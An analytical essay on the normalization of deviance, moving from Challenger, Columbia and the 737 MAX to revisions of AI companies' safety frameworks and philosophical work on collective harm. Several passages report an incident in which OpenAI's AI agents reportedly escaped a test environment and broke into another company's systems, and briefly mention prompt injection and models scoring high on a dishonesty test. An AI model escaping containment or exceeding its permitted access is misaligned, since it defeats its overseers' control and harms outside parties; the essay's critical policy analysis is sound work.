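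NASA also came to treat a lack of knowledge as a reason to fly. Its 1980 list of critical parts stated that no one knew whether the backup ring would seal late in ignition, yet NASA classed the joint as having a backup for two more years. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes how, on the eve of the Challenger launch, managers told the worried engineers that they would need to provide evidence. The engineers did not have enough data on how the rings worked below 53°F. NASA had never flown in such cold, which made the launch riskier and the objection harder to prove.

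Some of the missing evidence was in NASA's files. That night, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

How reassuring were 24 flights without a disaster? If each flight had a 4 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving all 24 would be

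0.96^24 ≈ 38 percent.

A safe record of that length practically rules out a one-in-two risk of failure per flight, but it doesn't show whether a shuttle will fail once in 25 flights or once in a thousand. After 1984, the rings gave more direct evidence of the risk than the record of safe landings did.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each survival made people think the next attempt was less risky. Vaughan disagreed. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote, because engineering analysis as well as past success had convinced people that it was safe to fly (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The record partly supports her, since from 1984 engineers calculated limits and tested rings against them. But in 1985 the damage went far beyond the calculated limit and flights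 continued, so by then Feynman's description also fits.

NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible and improved its tracking of anomalies, but these changes did not prevent a similar process from leading up to the loss of Columbia 17 years later. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the shuttle's wing. Sedlar and colleagues note that foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and that NASA had downgraded the problem to a less serious category months before the disaster. Vaughan blames budget cuts and schedule pressure from outside the agency, along with a safety organisation that again lost staff and never gained real independence. The official Columbia report agrees with her closely, but she worked on the investigation's staff, so the report does not independently confirm her theory.

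### Drift without a warning sign

At NASA the sequence began with a surprise, but standards can also slip while people look for cheaper or easier ways to do ordinary work. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen modelled this in 1997. Managers try to cut costs, workers try to keep their workload bearable, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe operation. Sedlar and colleagues write that Rasmussen considered this typical of organisations under such pressures and warned that people mistake reliability for safety. They also describe research on train drivers, who had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could run faster. On some journeys, drivers were never clear of cautionary signals, so the signals no longer prompted them to slow down.

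Sidney Dekker, in *Drift into Failure* (2011), described how such changes build on one another under sustained competition. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. A team that would refuse to cut testing from ten days to four might agree to drop one day on each of six releases.

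Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing wanted to compete with a new Airbus model, and modifying the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. But the larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. At first, MCAS was a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

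The MCAS changes resemble the chain of hip implants more than the O-rings, because each assessment apparently started from a design that earlier assessments had approved. Most of the changes were made before the plane carried passengers, so the assessors had no record of safe passenger flights to reassure them.

The case also fits Vaughan's account of sincere but mistaken belief less well than Barkett and colleagues suggest. They write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns. They also cite a congressional finding that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, overruled their own engineers. Where that happened, some people in the organisation still saw the danger, but others had the power to proceed anyway.

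### What the accident cases can support

The review by Sedlar and colleagues is weaker support than Barkett and colleagues suggest when they cite it as consistent evidence of these processes in every industry it examined. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers that used "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", and narrowed the 147 results to 33, mostly from healthcare, heavy industry and transport. A search for papers that use a concept will mostly return work by researchers who found it useful, so this one could hardly have turned up an industry in which researchers had looked for normalization and found none.

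One researcher coded the passages and discussed the codes with the others. They grouped the results into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership and a lack of negative consequences. They did not grade the studies' quality with a formal tool, because most of the literature was conceptual. By their count, 21 of the 33 studies relied on secondary data and seven more were case studies. They call their model preliminary and untested, and say that behavioural research is badly needed.

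The choice of cases is a deeper problem. Suppose 1,000 projects let their standards slip and five of them end in disaster. Investigators find slipping standards in all five, but they would have found the same in the other 995, which nobody investigates. To learn whether slipping matters, they would also need to know how often projects that kept their standards ended in disaster. If that rate was also five in 1,000, slipping made no difference. According to one paper in the review, shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely lead to serious safety problems, which helps explain why people keep taking them. Barkett and colleagues accept that their own three cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure.

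Some evidence avoids part of this difficulty. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study which found that the number of anomalies NASA reported per shuttle mission fell in the years before both disasters. The researchers think staff had stopped reporting familiar problems, but engineers also fix problems, which would lower the count. The O-ring record is more persuasive because engineers measured the damage after each flight, and their measurements show it getting worse while managers kept approving launches.

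These cases give a safety reviewer good reason to think that competent and honest colleagues could turn her exception into normal practice. She can't work out from them whether the chance of this is 5 percent or 10 percent, and her decision depended on that difference.

### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind past disasters are already at work in the companies that build frontier models. The first is production pressure. Companies race one another, and governments treat the race as a matter of national security, so a test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle. They claim that people who argue for caution now bear the burden of proof, just as at NASA. Their support for this claim is thin. Three of the four works they cite date from 2014 to 2018, before any company had a safety framework, so those works could not have covered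 how companies apply one. On paper, OpenAI's rule on sufficient safeguards still places the burden on those who want to release a highly capable model. Outsiders can't see whether that holds in a meeting a week before a rival's launch.

The argument about false assurance from past success is stronger. Each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next is more capable. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's term to AI products in an essay discussed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). Rehberger was concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. He observed that companies increasingly let models take consequential actions based on untrusted text, and that some drop human oversight because "it worked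 last time". A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was at NASA, because hot gas put pressure on the O-rings at every launch, whereas a model's safeguards are tested only when a skilled attacker tries to get past them.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way hierarchy and division of labour can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody intends to. The 18 pages that became one chart are an example. NASA's chief engineer told the Rogers Commission that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a reliable backup. Barkett and colleagues suggest that safety findings in AI companies may likewise fail to reach or influence the people who decide on releases. They point to researchers who resigned and said publicly that their companies put products before safety. But a resignation doesn't show that the information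 didn't reach the leadership, who may have heard the concern and disagreed.

Barkett and colleagues think weakened oversight is perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI. NASA's safety organisation depended for money and authority on the agency it was checking, and it lost staff as the number of flights rose. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. AI companies' published procedures show that they mostly judge their own models, and much of the expertise needed to check those models is inside the same companies. Weakened oversight is therefore the best documented of the four mechanisms, although "weakened" may be the wrong word because outside oversight of AI was never strong.

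Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their paper. They say they cannot offer a "smoking gun" because the full evidence of drift usually appears only after a disaster. Resignations and loosened policies are consistent with drift, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. They propose to distinguish the two by checking whether policy revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves. Investigators could measure a burnt O-ring in thousandths of an inch, but it's often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a fault. AI companies also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

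The pauses of 2026 don't rule out drift, since NASA also stopped for the cracked fuel duct while it let the O-ring damage build up. Barkett and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. That incident doesn't establish drift, because an anomaly is only the first step in normalization. OpenAI published a report on it and announced that it would rewrite its safety framework, which is not how people treat something they consider normal. A clearer sign of normalization would be a review two years later in which someone described a new escape as within experience.

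### The four-day test after a year

Suppose the reviewer approves the modest upgrade after four days of testing and nothing goes wrong. Two months later, a colleague with a slightly larger upgrade and a deadline checks how long the last one took and also plans for four days. His tests find nothing either, and users report no harm. By the fifth release, four days is the default. When a tester asks for ten, her manager asks what she expects to find in the extra six days, which she can't know without running the tests.

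The company then schedules four days to review a major new model. Every step has been honest, but the calendar recorded only the number of days, without the first reviewer's reason for it.

The earlier example assumed that the missing tests would catch a serious flaw in one minor upgrade out of 200. At that rate, ten upgrades in a row would be free of such flaws about 95 percent of the time. Suppose that for major models the figure is one in 20. Skipping the tests then costs 5 points of expected harm per release for a gain of 2, so it is a bad decision every time. Yet the chance that ten major models in a row have no such flaw is still

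0.95^10 ≈ 60 percent.

The company would probably see a clean record and take it as support for the shorter test. The record might stay clean even if a safeguard had a flaw, since someone who gets past the safeguard has little reason to report the flaw.

NASA recovered most of its boosters and could inspect the O-rings. The AI company has no comparable evidence unless, after release, it runs the six days of tests it skipped. If it does, and keeps finding no problems in minor upgrades, four days may be the better standard for them.

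## How to tell the erosion of a standard from a justified revision

If four days of testing are enough for minor upgrades, the reviewer's exception led her company to a better rule. Asking whether staff should accept releases that weaken a safety norm seems to assume that the norm was right to begin with, and it may not have been. Whoever chose ten days may have done so only because an early model took that long to test. Developers wrote many of their standards before anyone had tested models like the ones they now sell, so some of those standards are probably wrong.

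In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky objects that people treat AI safety frameworks as a "sacred cow". He worked with METR on the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and later led the redesign of Anthropic's. He writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy. He argues that a bad rule takes staff away from more useful safety work, and that people who find it unreasonable tend to follow its letter and ignore its purpose. They may also come to resent safety rules in general.

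Anthropic's first policy may have contained a rule of this kind. Stricter safeguards applied automatically if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation. The company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the level first considered, did not call for the stricter safeguards, and if it was right, keeping the trigger would have protected nobody.

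The definition of erosion excludes such changes when new evidence about safety justifies them. But people who lower a standard can nearly always give a reason, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough.

### Questions to ask about a change

A staff member who sees a standard change can ask:

- What new evidence about safety supports the change? For the four-day test, it could be the results of the six skipped days, if the company runs them after release.
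- Did the company decide on the change before it had a release that needed it?
- Did it publish the change and its reasons? For an unwritten custom, a note to the staff who rely on it might be enough.
- Will the new rule apply to later cases? "Four days for upgrades that gain little on our capability tests" is a rule that someone can enforce against the next manager. "Four days this time" isn't.
- Would the company have made the change without a rival's release? Staff can rarely be sure, but they can find out whether anyone had proposed it before the rival's announcement.

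The question about evidence matters most because it follows from the definition. The other questions are about how the company reached its decision, and their answers can mislead. A company can announce a bad change months ahead and explain it at length, or discover during a release that a test is broken and rightly drop it that week.

Evidence that a safeguard is too expensive is easy to mistake for evidence that people are safe without it. Dropping a safeguard only because of its expense is erosion as defined here, although it may still be the right decision if the safeguard achieved little.

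The timing of a change can help distinguish erosion from justified revision. Gallagher describes an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but it had not written that exemption into the framework a week earlier. There might be a case for such an exemption, though Gallagher thinks dishonesty is more dangerous in models that act on their own.

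### Comparing revisions with a calendar

It is hard to tell from a single change whether a standard is eroding, so Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether many revisions, taken together, follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitive events such as a rival's release, which would suggest drift. They also expect drift to make procedures more permissive and provisions for matching competitors more entrenched, whereas learning should lead companies to qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds.

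To run this test, researchers would need every version of each company's framework and model reports, with each revision coded as stricter or looser, and dated lists of competitive events and safety incidents. Barkett and colleagues suggest adding the accounts of safety researchers who have left the companies to the same timeline, to see whether independent witnesses describe the same pattern. They say the public revision histories are already sufficient to test their predictions, but they leave this to future work, and apparently nobody has published a result.

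The result might be hard to interpret, because rivals release models so often. Suppose three rivals each release a major model every 90 days, on unrelated dates. The chance that at least one of them did so in the 30 days before a given revision is

1 − (2/3)^3 ≈ 70 percent,

even if the revision had nothing to do with them. Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026. If all eight revisions had closely followed a rival's release, that would still happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. Researchers would need to pool several companies and fix their list of events in advance. Ideally, the people judging whether a revision was stricter wouldn't know its date.

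The test would also count it towards drift when a company correctly learns that a rule is useless and loosens its policy. Researchers should therefore give more weight to when a policy changes than to whether it becomes more permissive, and they would still have to read the evidence behind each change.

### How Anthropic loosened the details of its pledge

Anthropic's policy has the longest public history of revisions, and the company has given reasons for most of them. The first version, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies,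 and Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge but loosened the testing rules. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations and removed the requirement for a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the danger threshold. It disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and said that no available technique could confidently predict one. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, but in that case it kept the expectation that tests would use them and began tracking the gaps. The same version added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

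In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of people its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop from stealing a model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (prompting that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees.

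Anthropic put ASL-3 into force for the first time that same month. Its argument about insiders is plausible, but the company cited no new finding. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered technical employees who already had access to the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He considers protecting the weights from those employees unrealistic in the time the company had. The published argument may be sound, but it may not be the only reason for the change.

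### The end of the pledge in February 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its general pledge to pause with a promise to delay only in particular competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. It turned its detailed requirements for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, and replaced them with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a Roadmap goal just because it failed to meet that goal. If the company holds to this, it would rule out one common form of erosion.

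The first of Anthropic's three main reasons for the change was that its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and neither did a long laboratory trial. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had taken precautions anyway, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act.

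Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

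Karnofsky puts more weight on faults in the design. He credits the old policy with real achievements, above all protections against jailbreaks, an ambitious but achievable goal that needed work from many departments. The ASL-4 goals seemed so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have obliged Anthropic to stop or slow down, perhaps for years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he wanted it gone.

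If Karnofsky is right, the pledge was making the company's safety evidence less trustworthy, which is a reason to change it that has nothing to do with profit. However, he is an Anthropic employee defending a change he had sought for about a year, and outsiders can't check how much pressure staff were under to report good news. A company whose staff are under that pressure could instead have someone outside make the judgement and keep the pledged consequence.

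Gallagher thinks Anthropic backed away from a commitment once it became burdensome. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher thinks the requirements were not wrong, and that the policy failed because they applied only to Anthropic. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, said in Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the companies "succumb to the incentives" and should have pushed to turn their promises into law.

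The policy advocate Nathan Calvin also listed the change among his reasons for distrusting Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices it had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and strictly filtering biology questions. Those sacrifices are relevant to Anthropic's character, but they don't settle whether this revision was justified.

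### Applying the questions to Anthropic

The answers for the three main changes are mixed.

| Question | Longer testing interval, 2024 | Narrower security standard, 2025 | End of the general pledge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence about safety? | Some, from experience of rushed tests | An argument, but no new finding cited | Partly |
| Decided before a release needed it? | No, after a missed deadline | Only just, if at all | Yes |
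| Published with reasons? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applies to later cases? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely without rivals? | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |

The evidence behind the 2026 change was mostly about how hard risk is to measure. Anthropic had not learned that its future models would be safer than it once thought. Its old policy treated uncertainty as a reason for more protection, so greater uncertainty by itself hardly justifies promising less. Karnofsky's testimony about distorted assessments is better evidence for the change, but it comes from one person with a stake in it.

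Karnofsky and Anthropic differ on how rivals influenced the revision. Karnofsky says it was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws, while Anthropic writes in the policy itself that "a collective action problem" drove the change. Neither account points to a particular rival's release. But Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, so the case for dropping the pledge would have been much weaker without competitors.

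Anthropic does better on timing, since it announced the change before it had to make the choice for a particular model. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had waited until the last moment, it would have shown other companies that they could scrap a promise as soon as it became awkward. Still, the company could see the choice coming, because its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years.

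*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. It had also redefined the threshold since February. In July it specified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It is therefore uncertain whether the old pledge would have required a pause in November.

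The announcement gives Karnofsky's argument some support, because he predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once admitting risk no longer required it to stop. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks.

Anthropic seems to have strengthened some of its safety practices since February and weakened others. In April it gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. One Roadmap goal was an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though this was Anthropic's own assessment. But Anthropic also stopped giving the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and guaranteed only that at least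 200 people would receive them.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is harder to classify. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic raised the standards it required before training and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. So the company still slowed down after giving up its general promise to do so. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky feared the old requirements might take.

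### The same questions for OpenAI

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework less often. Its main relaxation was the competitor clause of April 2025, which it published with conditions and wrote as a general rule. But the clause applies only after a rival's release, so the question of evidence remains open until OpenAI uses the clause.

A company can also change a standard by reinterpreting it without changing its text. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only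 for models that could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI had always intended the narrower meaning, it stated that meaning alongside a release that depended on it. It also relied on the model lacking an ability that OpenAI could not reliably measure. OpenAI disclosed the issue, so outsiders could argue about it, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release. This case looks more like erosion than Anthropic's ending of its pledge does, although far fewer people would have noticed it.

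The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 followed a safety incident, the escape of its agents in July. Under Barkett and colleagues' timing criterion, that would count as some evidence of learning, but it doesn't show whether the new text is stricter.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

Some companies argue for "iterative deployment", which means releasing models early and often, before fully understanding them, in order to learn from their use. No laboratory can anticipate everything that millions of people will try, so the idea is to find problems while models are still fairly weak and to give the public time to adjust. This reasoning responds to a problem that Barkett and colleagues take from David Collingridge's 1980 work. A technology is easiest to control early, but people don't understand its effects until it is in wide use.

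On this view, the reviewer's four-day approval could be a way of gathering evidence. But the same argument could excuse almost any shortened test.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said in 2026 that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, which he thought "maybe briefly made sense in the GPT-3 era", when models were far weaker. He was responding to the resignation of David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework. Brundage still agreed that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise. But he objected to their shipping products with flaws they already knew about, which speeds up releases without helping the companies learn faster.

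An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success". He argued that if people had now learned that making models much more powerful was too dangerous, they had learned it through this process. Brundage answered that he had no regrets if the term only meant getting some real-world experience. He objected that it had given companies a licence to be sloppy, which he said he should have foreseen.

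They disagree less about the principle than about what companies have used it to justify. Roon is surely right that public use has revealed problems that testers missed. But he doesn't show that companies had to release known flaws to learn about them, or that they would have learned less from a smaller trial. The July escape, one of the most alarming discoveries of 2026, came from a test rather than a product on sale.

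Barkett and colleagues warn that a company repeats NASA's reversal of the burden of proof if it expands access by default and stops only when someone proves a failure. They would require positive evidence of safety before each expansion, and give the power to halt to people who don't answer to those who want to release.

For the four-day upgrade, the reviewer could ask what the company expects to learn from customers that it would not learn from six more days of testing. An early release to a small group may be a sensible way to learn how people will use a new feature. But her own experts can test whether the safeguards withstand a skilled attacker before the release.

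## Whether a small contribution to a large erosion is wrong

Suppose that ten days of testing is the better standard for major models, and that the reviewer's company gradually cuts testing to four days through separate approvals. The cut does serious harm. Yet each reviewer who approved a short test can say that the upgrade she reviewed was safe, that her approval was one of many, and that the norm would probably have changed without it. If all of them are right, it is hard to say who did anything wrong.

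Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades, usually with examples such as pollution, overfishing and voting. Julia Nefsky calls the problem these cases raise the problem of collective impact in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023).

### Reasonable steps to a bad result

*The tyranny of small decisions*, by the economist Alfred Kahn (1966), describes how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. People took the bus or the plane in good weather and the train when nothing else was running. Those tickets didn't cover the railway's costs, so it ended the service. Kahn thought residents like himself would have paid something every year to keep the trains, but their only choice had been how to travel on a particular day. He concluded that a hundred consumers can bring about an outcome they would not have voted for (quoted in Futility Closet,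 *A Closed Road*, 2016).

Nobody at the reviewer's company votes on a four-day standard either, because staff only decide about the next upgrade. Kahn's reasoning suggests asking them directly whether they would choose four days as the rule for major models. If the people who approved five short tests would have chosen that rule, the small decisions led to a result they accept. If they would have rejected it, something is wrong with the way the company decides. But Kahn did not blame anyone for taking the bus, and a flaw in the company's process doesn't by itself make any single approval wrong.

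One person can get into the same trouble alone. Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that sends an electric current through his body. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes the device as having 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. The man can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agony. Once a week he may compare all the settings, then must return to his current one and decide whether to go up by one. Each step up earns him $10,000 and is permanent.

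Every week the offer looks good to the self-torturer, because he gets the money for a change he can't feel. If he always accepts, he ends up with $10 million and such terrible pain that he would give all the money back to return to setting 0. Quinn thought most people were like the self-torturer in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's example of people who care about their looks but know that one more bite won't make them fatter.

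Quinn's advice was to pick an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains why the standard theory of rational choice can't support this. If the man plans to stop at 15, he will still prefer 16 once he gets there, and under the theory it is irrational to pass up something he prefers, all things considered. Quinn concluded that the theory needed to change. One approach, which White (2015) considers in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. A plausible answer is that the man needs a reason he didn't have when he made the plan, and he always knew about the next $10,000.

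A company that adopts a ten-day test knows that deadlines will come, so a rival's release next week is a poor reason to abandon the plan. The company would have a good reason if it discovered that testers could do the same work in four days. Unlike the self-torturer, the company can go back to ten days, provided someone still remembers why it tested for that long.

### Parfit on what people do together

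The self-torturer hurts only himself, but a shorter test can benefit a company while the public bears the risk. Shortening the test is therefore a moral problem as well as a problem of rational planning. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) includes a chapter on bad reasoning about such cases, "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics".

A person's contribution should be judged by what would have happened without it, and it is a mistake to give each person an equal share of the result instead. Suppose that a hundred miners are trapped and that four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four others are already going, and you could save ten people somewhere else. If you join the four, your equal share as one of five is twenty lives. But the miners will live without you and the ten others won't, so you should save the ten. Similarly, a reviewer who was one of twenty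 to approve short tests did not necessarily cause a twentieth of the damage. Her approval may have made the difference to all of the damage or to none of it.

Another mistake is to consider only the effects of a single act. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit therefore claimed that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He applied this only to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently because, he noted, a larger group could include people who had nothing to do with it.

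People also go wrong by ignoring tiny chances. A nuclear engineer might dismiss a one-in-a-million chance that a component will cause a catastrophe on a given day. But with many such components in many reactors, a catastrophe would come fairly soon. Small risks add up across many AI models in the same way.

The last two mistakes are to ignore effects that are very small or that nobody can perceive. In the "Bad Old Days" of Parfit's example, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought these "Harmless Torturers" were acting just as wrongly as they used to.

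He made the same point about doing good. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand wounded, intensely thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice, yet everyone should pour. Keeping to a ten-day test may be similar, since one reviewer who does so has very little effect on what her colleagues expect.

Under Parfit's principle, each torturer acts wrongly if they cause suffering together, each knows this, and each believes that enough of the others will do their part. The condition about belief makes the case against the first reviewer to approve a short test weaker than the case against the fifth, even though the first started the series. The fifth can see that others are doing the same, while the first has much less reason to think anyone will follow.

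Parfit later gave up the appeal to sets of acts. In *What We Together Do* (1988), which he described as a very rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to consider the effects of what we do together. We may be able to condemn the two gunmen without that appeal, because in any realistic case neither could be certain that the other would hit, so each shot made the man's death more likely.

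### Kagan on the chance of making a difference

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan defended consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results. He thought it could handle collective harm by looking at one act at a time.

His main example is buying a chicken from a factory farm. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases then change nothing, but a shopper who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken's suffering. Crate size hardly matters, because a bigger crate lowers the chance and raises the harm in the same proportion.

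More generally, suppose that *n* people do something that causes a total harm *B* and a total benefit *g*. If one of the acts triggers the harm and nobody knows which, each act has an expected value of

*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*,

which is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total benefit.

Kagan then corrects a simplification. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, even the person who bought the fiftieth made no difference, because the butcher would still have ordered two crates after 66 sales. If he sells exactly 50, every buyer made a difference. So the shopper should ask how many people will buy chickens that day, not where he is in the queue. Kagan accepts that if the shopper somehow knew there would be exactly 66 other sales, buying a chicken would do no expected harm, unless it encouraged other people to buy chickens.

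Kagan says that encouraging others to do the same is often significant, but he sets it aside. In a company, this encouragement is most of the problem, because an exception weakens a safety norm mainly when other people learn of it. Buying a chicken, by contrast, counts towards the butcher's order even if nobody sees the purchase.

The expected harm of one act can also be much lower than the average. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that replies like Kagan's fail because supply chains have buffers, and a shopper who knew enough about them could be fairly sure that one purchase was far from the point where it would change production. Similarly, if a company's leaders have turned down ten requests for shorter tests and explained why each time, one small exception is probably far from the point where ten-day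 tests stop being the custom. Dividing the whole loss by the number of exceptions would then greatly exaggerate the expected harm of hers.

### Harms without a tipping point

Kagan makes the stronger claim that every collective harm of this kind has at least one triggering act. He imagines asking the victim of an electric torture device, at each setting, whether he is in pain. The victim answers no at 0 and yes at 1,000, so his answer must change somewhere in between. The victim may miss the difference if he compares only neighbouring settings. But if he compares each setting with 0, he may find that 66 feels the same as no current and 67 doesn't. Kagan credits Arntzenius and McCarthy with a similar idea in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997).

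Nefsky objected in 2011 that some harms have no precise trigger. Richard Chappell's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) discusses an example in which villagers gradually overfish a lake, and there may be no single fish whose capture ruins the stock. If no catch triggers the harm, no villager runs a 1 in *n* risk of triggering it, and Kagan's formula does not apply. Chappell replies that such examples misdescribe the facts, because either many catches each make things slightly worse or a few make things much worse, and the expected harm is about the same either way.

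In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) says that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but did not show that Kagan's conclusion was false. He argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, but that crossing it need not cause any harm that matters morally. For example, there might be an exact exception at which "ten days is our norm" becomes false, even though no model gets less testing because that threshold was crossed.

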